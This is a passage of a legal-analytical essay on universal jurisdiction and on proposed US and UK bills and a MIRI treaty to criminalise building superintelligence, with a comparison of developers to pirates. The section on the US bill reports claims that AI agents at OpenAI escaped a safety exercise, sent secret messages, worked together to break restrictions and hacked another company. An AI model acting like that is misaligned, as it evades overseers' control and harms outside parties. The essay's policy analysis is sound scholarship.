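| Before 1988 | 286 | 1 |
| 1988–1997 | 342 | 8 |
| 1998–2007 | 503 | 18 |
| 2008–2017 | 815 | 34 |

Langer and Eason take these figures as proof that universal jurisdiction is expanding, although many scholars believed it was dying. The number of trials is better evidence for this than the number of complaints. Anyone can file a complaint, and many are confidential. The total for the last decade also includes an estimated 300 suspects from a single German investigation into the war in Syria. Without them the figure would be about 515, barely more than in the decade before. Trials are public, expensive and controlled by officials, and the second search found no earlier trial that the first had missed. From 2008 to 2017 these national courts completed 34 trials, while the International Criminal Court finished seven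 for core crimes, two of which ended early without a judgment.

But the number of completed trials remains small. Only about three in every hundred complaints had led to one by the end of 2017. Other counts are even lower. *The application of universal jurisdiction in the fight against impunity* (2016), a study for the European Parliament, put the total at under two dozen trials, all but one of them in Western Europe. Part of the gap probably comes from different counting methods, since some trials had several defendants. Garrod, who denied that the Somali piracy trials were universal jurisdiction cases in the usual sense, raises a similar objection to the trials counted here. He argues that courts tried these suspects under treaties, on behalf of states with a link to the crime. Langer and Eason reply that a treaty can itself be a source of universal jurisdiction, and that some convictions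 did not rest on a treaty.

The more recent *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026), by the Swiss human rights organisation TRIAL International and its partners, covers 86 cases in 20 countries, with 34 new cases and 23 convictions in 2025. Kosovo, Peru, Poland and Türkiye took steps towards such cases for the first time. One of those convicted was a Russian national, for war crimes in Ukraine in 2014; the court was Finnish, according to The Brussels Times' *European courts expand reach with universal jurisdiction over war crimes, genocide* (2026).

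These numbers are not comparable with the earlier surveys because TRIAL International also includes cases based on the nationality of the offender or the victim, and lists open investigations as well as trials. The previous edition covered 95 cases in 16 countries, according to FIDH's *Universal jurisdiction annual review* (2025), a notice from one of the partner organisations. More countries now take part, but the number of cases has stayed roughly level, so the totals do not support TRIAL International's remark that the figures grow every year.

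### Who stands trial, and where

Sweden held nine of the 34 trials between 2008 and 2017, Finland and Germany five each, and France four. Austria, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway held two each, and Belgium, Senegal and the United Kingdom one each. China, Russia and the United States held none.

The defendants have mostly been people no government wanted to protect. Langer found that those tried up to 2010 were mainly Nazis, former Yugoslavs and Rwandans. He attributes this to politicians' incentives. A trial pleases human rights groups and voters who care about atrocities abroad, but the defendant's own government may lobby, threaten or retaliate. A trial also costs money. Britain reportedly spent £3 million on the investigation and two trials of one Afghan warlord, Faryadi Zardad. A government therefore does best to prosecute what Langer calls low-cost defendants, whose home states are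 weak, indifferent or glad to see them convicted. He suggests that universal jurisdiction over piracy has caused less controversy because few governments stand up for pirates.

Nearly all recent defendants already lived in the country that tried them. Of all those tried up to 2017, 65 per cent had applied for asylum there before the case began. Finnish immigration officials opened an inquiry into two Iraqi brothers because of what the men had put in their asylum applications. A Belgian court convicted Etienne Nzabonimana of war crimes after a Rwandan refugee recognised him in a Brussels grocery shop. Germany has asked asylum seekers whether they witnessed international crimes.

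Officials usually prefer to deport suspected war criminals because deportation is cheaper than a trial. But human rights treaties forbid states from sending anyone to a country where they face a real risk of serious harm, and a home government at war may be unable to take the suspect back. Prosecution can then be the only alternative to letting the suspect live freely among refugees. Special police units, new laws passed as countries joined the International Criminal Court, and mobile phone videos have also made trials easier.

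Langer (2015), in *Universal Jurisdiction is Not Disappearing*, distinguishes two roles a state can take in universal jurisdiction cases. It can act as a "global enforcer" that pursues the worst criminals wherever they are, or it can follow the "no safe haven" idea and only refuse to shelter them. Under the second approach, which has become more common, who is tried depends on migration. For example, Syrian officials appear to have committed most of the international crimes in Syria's civil war, but the early trials in Europe dealt mainly with members of other groups because more of them had fled there.

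### Belgium and Spain

Belgium and Spain came closest to enforcing universal jurisdiction worldwide, but both later scaled back. In 1993 Belgium gave its courts power over war crimes committed anywhere, and in 1999 it added genocide and crimes against humanity. The suspect did not have to be in Belgium, and victims could start proceedings themselves by complaining to an investigating judge. In 2001 a Brussels jury convicted four Rwandans who were living in the country, and hardly any government objected.

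Complaints against more powerful people followed. Survivors of the 1982 massacre in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps filed a complaint against Ariel Sharon, then Israel's prime minister, and Israel recalled its ambassador from Belgium. In 2003 Iraqis filed complaints against former US president George H. W. Bush and the American general Tommy Franks. The US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, responded that the United States would not pay towards NATO's new headquarters in Brussels while the law stood. Belgium's parliament repealed it that August. Under the replacement, Belgian courts can generally act only if the suspect is Belgian or lives in Belgium, the victim was Belgian or had lived there for at least three years, or a treaty requires them to act.

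Spain had a similarly open statute from 1985. Judge Baltasar Garzón used it in 1998 to ask Britain to arrest Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, who was in London for medical treatment. British police arrested him, but the government eventually let him go home on grounds of ill health. In 2005 a Spanish court convicted an Argentine naval officer, Adolfo Scilingo, of crimes against humanity over the killing of 30 prisoners in Argentina, none of whom was shown to be Spanish.

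Spanish judges later opened cases against officials of the United States, Israel, Rwanda and China. The American, Israeli and Rwandan governments protested, according to a comment on ICC Forum. In 2009 parliament limited such cases to those with a suspect in Spain, Spanish victims or some other relevant link to the country. A case about Tibet survived, and in early 2014 a judge ordered the arrest of the former Chinese president Jiang Zemin. Weeks later parliament narrowed the law again. For genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, it now covers only Spaniards, foreigners who habitually live in Spain, and foreigners present there whom Spain has refused to extradite. Spain had to drop the cases against Chinese officials after persistent pressure from Beijing, according to Ethics & International Affairs (2017).

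Langer's theory explains why Belgium and Spain both retreated. Private groups and independent judges there could open cases that ministers would never have chosen, so ministers learned of the diplomatic consequences only afterwards and asked parliament to change the law. Fewer such cases began in Germany and England, where the executive has more control over prosecutions.

This had little effect on the worldwide total. France and Germany had received more complaints than Belgium even when Belgian law was at its broadest, and when Spain withdrew, victims took complaints elsewhere. Some of these complaints concerned Spain itself. Since 2010 an Argentine judge, María Servini de Cubría, has investigated crimes of the Franco dictatorship and issued arrest warrants for more than twenty people. Spanish courts refused to extradite them, ruling that too much time had passed.

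### The African Union's objection

In 2008 a Spanish judge charged 40 Rwandan officers and officials. They belonged to the movement that had ended the 1994 genocide and had governed the country ever since. That July the African Union's assembly of heads of state condemned such cases as an abuse of universal jurisdiction. It complained that judges from outside Africa were pursuing African leaders for political reasons and violating the sovereignty of African states.

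Defenders of universal jurisdiction respond to critics with data on past cases. Langer and Eason found that most complaints concerned people from outside Africa, and that 45.9 per cent of all defendants tried were African, 26.2 per cent European and 18 per cent from the Middle East. Most of the African defendants had become residents or citizens of the country that tried them. At that point, the International Criminal Court had tried only Africans.

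The reply is only partly convincing. The African share rose to 52.9 per cent in the last decade of the survey. The African Union also objected to arrest warrants for serving officials, and figures about trials of refugees do not settle whether those warrants were fair. Wolfgang Kaleck, a German human rights lawyer who has brought many such complaints, accepts that international justice is selective. He says it mostly reaches ordinary soldiers and leaders who have lost power, whom states can try with few political consequences. Langer's work also suggests a bias towards trying people without a powerful protector, many of whom happen to come from Africa.

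African courts have also used universal jurisdiction. Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, fled to Senegal after losing power. Senegalese judges at first held that they could not try him, and Belgium asked for his extradition. The African Union told Senegal in 2006 to try him "on behalf of Africa", and donors agreed to fund an €8.6 million budget. In 2016 a special court in Senegal, with judges from two African countries, convicted him of crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture, and sentenced him to life in prison. South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered the police in 2014 to investigate torture in Zimbabwe, even though the suspects were not in South Africa.

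Even so, Habré was a deposed ruler whose own country did not defend him. *The Uneven Application of Universal Jurisdiction*, published on EJIL: Talk!, distinguishes suspects who live with impunity, usually protected by their own government, from those who live in fear of that government and have often fled it. The underlying study found that 78 per cent of complaints against named suspects between 1983 and 2022 concerned people living with impunity, but that complaints against those living in fear were about thirty times as likely to end in a trial.

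## Who wants to make building superintelligence a crime, and what would the law say?

The courts that convicted Hissène Habré and Anto Furundžija enforced prohibitions that states had already accepted. No such prohibition covers building superintelligence, so anyone who wants to try a developer for it must first make it a crime. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to do this in the US Congress, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented another in the House of Commons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, has drafted a treaty. Neither bill has passed, and no state has adopted the treaty.

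### The US bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, as S.5493 in the Senate. They support the ban by citing recent failures to control AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find answers for their assignment.

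The senator's office also quoted promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards failed to keep pace with their systems, and complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour them. The bill would replace those promises with a criminal prohibition.

The bill's definition of superintelligence narrowed between the announcement and the introduction. Sanders and Casar's first summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). A system also counts if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The change matters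 because a system that only matches people across many tasks is closer to what the industry calls artificial general intelligence, which several companies are openly trying to build.

Besides superintelligence itself, the bill bans systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it describes as traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason, the first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

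Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for a company's internal use. The ban would apply to investors who fund one and universities that keep a copy of a downloadable one, as well as to the engineers who build it.

For systems below that line, the bill would impose a pause and then require licences. Work on any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations would stop at once and could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. A company would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release.

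Individuals who broke the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face dissolution, the "corporate death penalty".

Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American courts usually call people reckless if they knew of a substantial risk and ignored it without justification. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and later finds that it is also excellent at hacking. Its executives could not defend themselves just by showing that they had only meant it to write software. A prosecutor would ask whether they knew that the training might produce a model that could hack, and the company's own published warnings about its models could help prove that they did.

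The sponsors' summary relies on international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to stop foreign projects, and does not propose prosecuting anybody for work done abroad. That matters because American courts presume that a federal statute applies only at home unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Congress has sometimes done so, as in the statute against aiding a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, which also carries up to 20 years in prison and expressly covers acts abroad. Without a similar clause, an American engineer who moved to a country with no ban would probably be safe from prosecution at home, but an investor in California who paid for that work might not be, because the payment would come from the United States.

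Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill is unlikely to pass a Congress with Republican majorities, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He thinks some Republicans might vote for it.

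### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI, with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, wrote the text that Sobel took to Parliament on 8 September, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, may differ in detail from the version before Parliament, but it shows how the group would define the crime.

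The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously harm the security of the United Kingdom because it can defeat, evade or sideline the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The system need not be cleverer than people at most things, so one that could cripple the police and do little else might count. A system that outperformed every living scientist would not count unless it could also overcome the authorities.

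It would be an offence to do anything intended to develop such a system, or to help develop one. Helping would include work designed to materially improve any of four "precursor skills", provided the AI system can use the skill without meaningful human direction. The four are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Automating AI research would be a separate offence with the same penalties, but only where the AI system shapes the research and no human has approved its aims and methods before each major stage. A company could therefore continue to automate its research if its staff approved every stage.

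A developer could also commit the main offence through "reckless disregard". At least since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003, English courts have generally treated defendants as reckless only if they were aware of the risk. ControlAI's test is harsher and comes close to punishing carelessness, with a possible life sentence. A person who never gave the risk proper thought would also be guilty if a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted differently.

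Two further rules would make recklessness easier to prove. If somebody's work had materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume that there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. If a developer had ignored precautions set by the home secretary, that would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. In judging recklessness, the court would give credit for extra precautions only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence, so a system for containing one would not count. The draft treats creating superintelligence as wrong in itself, however safe its maker believed it to be, and hoping for benefits would be no defence to a charge of intentional development.

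The maximum sentence for an individual would be life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and more for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to order the forfeiture, and in most cases the destruction, of the model, its training data, the code and the hardware. Judges would have to consider how much control an offender had, so a chief executive could expect a heavier sentence than a junior engineer.

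The junior engineer would still be at risk, because the draft would treat anyone who took part in activities that contributed to another person's offence as having committed it too. To avoid liability, they would need to show that they had not intended to take part, could not reasonably have known and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. But the draft would give immunity to whistleblowers who act in good faith and treat people who report accidents more leniently. The ban would also bind the Crown, so it would apply to government laboratories.

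The draft also contains mistakes that matter in a criminal statute. For example, it attaches the penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions to a subsection that creates no offence but requires the home secretary to review them.

The draft creates an offence only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. A person abroad who directs or funds that work can commit the offence, so an American executive running a London training project from California could be committing it. Work carried out wholly outside the country is not an offence, even if a British citizen does it.

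ControlAI could have claimed wider jurisdiction, but its draft uses neither nationality nor the protective principle, even though the latter seems well suited to a definition that depends on damage to British security. If the engineer in the earlier example had changed planes at Heathrow, British police would have had no offence to arrest her for.

The draft leaves foreign projects to diplomacy. It would oblige the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban, to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting in each half of the year and to report to Parliament on progress. The home secretary would have to seek a treaty that provides for verification, inspection and enforcement, but the draft does not require it to include individual criminal liability, extradition or universal jurisdiction.

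The bill is unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that such bills very rarely pass because Parliament gives them so little time. The Commons scheduled the second reading, when MPs debate a bill's principles, for 13 November, but that debate probably did not happen. Five days later, the headline of Davies' *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (2026) described an upcoming debate, led by a Welsh MP from Plaid Cymru, as the first on the subject.

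More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Ministers have not ruled out all legislation, and Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

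Sobel had argued nine months earlier, in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), that his party, Labour, should regulate superintelligence. Labour's election manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and Sobel can fairly complain that the government has missed its timetable. But the manifesto did not promise a ban or life sentences, so the government can reject his bill without breaking a manifesto promise.

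### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI published its draft treaty online alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its researchers set out a longer version later that year in a paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Member states would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone else from building it on their territory. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is close to the second half of the American definition.

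Because nobody can safely test for that ability, the treaty would mostly regulate things inspectors can count. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the American pause would begin, and place large groups of AI chips under supervision. It would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, since better methods would let a developer train a dangerous system in a permitted run.

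These obligations fall on governments. Article IX leaves each state to decide how to punish people who break the rules, so one member could imprison a researcher for an act that another punished with a fine. The treaty itself therefore creates no crime, and it sets no common sentence or standard for what a person must have known or intended to be guilty.

Article XII would let members take protective actions, including the use of force, to stop dangerous AI development. This is the most drastic power in any of the proposals, but it does not give members jurisdiction over people. An air strike might destroy a data centre without bringing anyone before a court. The treaty also could not make such a strike lawful against a country that had not joined, because the UN Charter forbids force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a treaty cannot take away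 the rights of non-members.

A note to the draft treaty goes further on individual guilt and suggests extending crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately seek to create superintelligence. No article of the draft includes this suggestion, so a state that ratified the treaty would have no duty to act on it. The note also misdates the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, to 1988. States adopted the statute in 1998, but the error does not affect the note's argument.

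The note is also narrower than either bill because it covers only deliberate attempts. A few developers would fit that description by their own account. The company Safe Superintelligence, for example, is named after the goal, although it promises to pursue it safely. Others could say that they were building useful products and did not want superintelligence, even if they knew their work might lead to it. A charge of recklessness would fit them, but the note does not include one.

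Few proposals go even this far. Neither ControlAI's draft nor the American sponsors' summary names an international crime or claims universal jurisdiction. Legal theorists have proposed new crimes of destroying or endangering humanity, called omnicide and postericide, though mostly with nuclear war and climate change in mind. Another proposal would use the International Criminal Court as a model for AI. Campaigners have put far more effort into national bans and a treaty between governments than into courts that could try developers from any country.

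### Can a court tell what superintelligence is?

People must be able to find out in advance what the criminal law forbids. In the United States, a court can strike down a criminal statute if it gives ordinary people no fair warning or leaves police and prosecutors to decide for themselves what it covers. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the United Kingdom, requires that people can reasonably foresee what conduct is criminal. A ban on building superintelligence would be hard to write to these standards because there is no agreed way to recognise superintelligence.

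The American definition is hard to apply. It compares a system with human performance, but an average person and the best specialist perform very differently. It covers a system that beats humans in "most" domains or tasks, but there is no standard list of tasks. Today's models already surpass most people at mathematics and programming but still fail at things a child can do. Two honest experts could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether its makers had committed a crime.

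Definitions based on catastrophe avoid the problem of counting tasks but create a worse one, because no experiment can safely establish that a system is able to destroy humanity or defeat the British army. A jury would have to rely on experts' predictions about an event that had never happened.

The US Supreme Court dealt with similar guesswork in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary form of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The court held that this was too vague, but added that a jury may usually decide whether a defendant's actual conduct created a substantial risk. A prosecutor in a superintelligence case would have the advantage of an actual system and training run to point to, but the dispute would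 still depend on what the system could do in circumstances that nobody had seen.

All three texts try to reduce the uncertainty by adding criteria that are easier to measure. A company can calculate before a run begins whether it will use 10^25 operations. Precursor traits such as hacking can also be tested, at least in part. ControlAI's draft would let the home secretary specify tests and thresholds as evidence that a skill had materially improved, though the tests would not be conclusive.

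But the clearer rules are imprecise tests for superintelligence. The number of operations measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. A system may also have the precursor traits without being anywhere near superintelligence. A legislature that wants a clear rule may therefore have to ban many AI systems that it does not consider dangerous.

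The Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* attributes a defence of the American bill to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He argues that laws often regulate categories whose limits need expert interpretation, and that it might be too late to act by the time anyone could prove a system superintelligent. This argument works well for licensing, because a regulator can tell a company in advance whether its plan is acceptable and the company can change it, but less well for a prison sentence that depends on a judgment made after the event.

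The bills could meet much of the objection by making it a crime to train a large system without permission or to defy an order to stop. A defendant would then know exactly what was illegal. Both bills already contain the necessary provisions. The American bill has its charters and pause, and ControlAI's draft would let the home secretary suspend risky work, with up to two years in prison for anyone who disobeyed. Clearly defined offences like that one carry the shortest sentences in the British draft, while the longest are for vaguely defined offences.

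### Objections to a ban

Schlangen's main criticism of the American bill is that it would outlaw systems already in use. He cites the bill's sponsors, who said when they introduced it that current models can evade restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are among the six traits the bill bans. He also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Schlangen concedes that one could dispute whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also bans the capacity to automate it.

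He is right about the text he quotes, and the sponsors have not really denied it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is true, but it could still cover the leading ones. When the two announced the bill, he called on Congress to "immediately" ban AI systems too powerful to control, and according to the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The sponsors seem to want the law to cover today's most capable models. The US Constitution would prevent prosecutors from charging anyone for training a model before the ban. It would not protect a company that kept or deployed the model afterwards, because possession and deployment would be new acts.

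Some critics would object to a ban even if it worked perfectly. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that a ban on superintelligence would forgo large benefits. Casar answers that AI can still deliver "medical breakthroughs" under his bill. That is plausible for specialised systems and for general ones below the thresholds, but it does not address the claim that a superintelligent system would achieve things that weaker systems could not. The sponsors' reply to that claim is that nobody knows how to control such a system, so its benefits are not yet available.

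Another complaint is that a ban in one country would only hand the lead to its rivals. Casar acknowledged that some in the technology industry had objected to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address foreign competition. President Trump expressed the opposing view that week, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A government that believes this is unlikely to support the bill or to ask other countries to arrest its own developers.

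Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### The proposals compared

| | US bill (S.5493) | ControlAI's draft of the UK bill | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Before Congress | Private member's bill without government support | Proposal by a nonprofit |
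| Definition of superintelligence | Beats humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Could seriously damage UK security by overcoming the authorities | Could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
| Banned acts | Developing or deploying it; developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait | Developing, deploying or operating it; helping to develop it; automating AI research | Developing or deploying it; training runs above 10^24 operations; some research |
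| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | Intent or reckless disregard for development; intent for deployment and for automating research | Left to each state; a note mentions deliberate pursuit |
| Maximum penalty | 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10 per cent of turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines | Left to each state |
| Who is covered | People and companies, including funders | People, companies and the Crown | States directly; people through national law |
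| Reach abroad | No prosecutions for foreign work in the sponsors' summary | Only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK | Protective actions, including force |

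## Is a superintelligence developer like a pirate?

The American and British proposals do not seem intended to let courts try foreigners for work done wholly abroad. Anyone who wanted that would probably look first to piracy, the oldest crime that any state may try. How well the comparison works depends on whether the developer is an open company or a hidden group. An open company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic today, works publicly, and its home state's law permits the work. A hidden group would keep building superintelligence in secret after every state had banned it.

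### Danger and place

If the people who fear superintelligence are right, it would threaten all nations alike, more so than most pirates did. Some of these people work for companies that operate openly. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI act as people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks said that senior employees tend to be the most worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expects people to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence built without better safety methods, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A group developing superintelligence in secret would create the same danger, and no inspector could check its precautions.

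But this danger is a forecast, whereas a pirate has already attacked someone. States also do not need universal jurisdiction to act against a threat to everyone, because each could try to rely on the protective principle instead.

The comparison is weakest on location. Pirates attack on the high seas, where no state has territorial authority, but a data centre stands on some state's land, and that state can send inspectors, cut off the electricity or arrest the staff. It could do the same to a hidden group once it found them. Moving the computers onto a ship in international waters would not make the crew pirates, because they would not be attacking another ship. The state where the ship was registered would still have jurisdiction.

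The medieval treatment of vagabonds is a better precedent for the hidden group. *The Enemy of All Humanity* (Luban, 2018) notes that medieval Italian cities claimed universal jurisdiction among themselves over crimes by vagabonds, who had no fixed home and roamed between cities as pirates roamed the seas. A group that kept moving its work between rented data centres in different countries would pose a similar problem.

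### Private ends and the protection of a state

If the "private ends" in the definition of piracy mean private gain, a company that sells AI meets the test, but so did every privateer. If they mean ends that no state has authorised, the company probably still meets the test, because not banning superintelligence is different from authorising it, as a king authorised a privateer. On this second reading, a hidden group would also have private ends, even if its members hoped to cure diseases and wanted no money. The American bill would bring companies closer to privateers, because they would need a federal charter to build the advanced systems that remained legal.

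However, the people who broke a ban might not be private actors. The lawyer Demetrius Floudas wants a treaty to end for-profit development of advanced AI. He told Johannes C. in *‘Advanced AI should be treated similar to Weapons of Mass Destruction’* that he expects thousands of secret programmes to continue after such a treaty, but thinks states would run most of them. The staff of a secret government laboratory would work for their state and could expect its protection. They would be less like pirates than like a navy crew on a forbidden mission.

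Pirates' lack of a protecting state best explains the old rule that any state could try them, and this is where the open company differs most from a pirate. If a foreign court tried an American developer for work that was legal in California, the US government would almost certainly object. The company resembles a privateer in having a state to protect it, but unlike a privateer, it could not choose its victims if it lost control of a superintelligence.

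Governments can withdraw their protection. Sicking recounts that in 1386, to preserve Barcelona's trade with Alexandria, King Peter IV of Aragon distanced himself from a nobleman found guilty of piracy. Sicking adds that after most European powers gave up privateering in 1856, international law came to treat anyone outside a navy who raided ships for loot as a pirate. A worldwide ban on superintelligence could do much the same to a company developing it openly, which would lose its government's permission without having changed its work.

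A hidden group would have no government to protect it, provided it was hiding from its own government as well. Its members would still be nationals of some country, as pirates were, but the comparison depends on whether any government would object to a trial.

### Agreement and wickedness

When Justice Story defined piracy in 1820, he could cite authorities from many countries who agreed that it was a crime. Nobody could cite such agreement about an open company's work, which is legal where the company does it. The hidden group is different because, by definition, every state has banned what it does. But states that agree to ban something have not necessarily agreed that any of them may try any offender. It is also optimistic to assume that every state would join the ban. If one country stayed out, developers could move there and work openly.

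Wickedness of purpose is harder to judge. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Asked four months later whether he still thought that developing superintelligence was the greatest threat to the existence of mankind, he said yes. ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* quotes both remarks. They show that he knew of the danger and was pursuing the technology anyway, but not that he wanted anyone to be harmed. A pirate means to rob his victims, whereas the natural charge against a developer is recklessness, and the dispute would be over whether the risk was justified. Axios observes that almost nobody would accept a 10 per cent risk of death from a plane or a drug. Developers can answer that a company that slows down may fall behind its rivals, though every developer can make the same excuse.

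Luban argues instead that what set piracy apart was *lèse-majesté*, an insult to the authority of the ruler. Robbers on land also stole, kidnapped and killed, but they defied only one state, while pirates defied all of them. This would also explain why privateers were not treated as pirates, since a licence from any government removed the insult.

On that theory, a hidden group would be very like a pirate crew, since it would be defying every state in the world, even if its intentions were good. An open company obeys the law at home, so the comparison would not apply to it. The legal historian de Wilde (2018), in *Enemy of All Humanity*, doubts that the theory fits Cicero, because the Romans had no abstract idea of the state and their legal texts put pirates and land bandits in the same category. His objection is weaker against the theory as an account of later centuries, when there were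 many sovereign states to defy.

The hidden group is therefore much more like a pirate than the open company is. But it would still be working on some state's territory, and its members might sincerely believe they were helping everyone.

### The enemy of all humanity

Luban traces modern "enemies of humanity" to the tyrant and thinks they have little in common with pirates. Cicero wrote that people have no ties of fellowship with a tyrant and may rightly kill him. Unlike a pirate, who puts himself outside the law, a tyrant puts himself above it. Most organisers of genocide and many torturers have worked for a state, and Luban argues that foreign courts may try such people because a country's law cannot in practice reach the people who run the country.

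An open company also faces little risk from its domestic courts, but only because the legislature has not banned its work. Luban's enemy of humanity also commits tyrannical cruelties that attack people's ability to live together in a political community. An engineer who loses control of a machine does not do this, and a ruler who used superintelligence to crush all opposition would fit Luban's description far better.

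The label has a bad history. De Wilde describes how Cicero called his political opponents pirates and bandits and, as consul in 63 BC, ordered the execution of several of Catiline's associates without a trial. In 1563 the jurist Pierino Belli wrote that even private persons could attack pirates and kill them. In 1580 King Philip II of Spain declared William of Orange, the leader of the Dutch revolt, an enemy of all humanity and offered a reward for his death. An assassin shot William four years later.

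During the French Revolution, the Jacobins used the phrase against the king and later turned to "enemies of the people". A 1794 law denied them a lawyer and let courts convict them without witnesses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government lawyer John Yoo cited pirates and slave traders as people so bad that the law had not protected them. He was defending the government's claim that the Geneva Conventions did not cover suspected terrorists.

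The German jurist Carl Schmitt warned in 1932 against anyone who claims to fight for humanity. He argued that wars are fought by particular states, never by humanity as a whole. A state that claims to fight in humanity's name denies that its enemy is human, and may then stop at nothing. Two years later Schmitt publicly defended Hitler's killing of opponents without trial, citing the German people's right to life. His defence shows that a government can also invoke "the people" to justify such violence, though it does not refute his warning about "humanity".

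Hannah Arendt, the philosopher who reported on Adolf Eichmann's trial, made the narrower objection that comparing him to a pirate avoided the central problem of the case. A pirate acts for himself in a place that no state governs, whereas Eichmann served a criminal state and acted under its laws. Arendt still called him an enemy of humanity, because she believed that genocide injures humanity itself as well as its victims. Her point about piracy also applies to open companies, whose managers could also say that they had obeyed the law, although a state does not become criminal by permitting AI research.

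The philosopher Antony Duff argued in 2010 that the label made no sense in a courtroom. A trial calls a member of a community to account under rules that its members share. An enemy or an outlaw belongs to no such community, so others can only kill him or make him harmless.

Luban answers that the label is safe only if it means a criminal who has a right to a fair trial and humane punishment. He would allow violence against such a person only when capture is impossible. He thinks a trial brings the accused back into humanity, because it treats him as a fellow human who must answer for what he did. Israel's prosecutor had said that such criminals bore the mark of Cain, but Luban notes that in the Bible God marks Cain so that nobody will kill him.

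### Luban's critics

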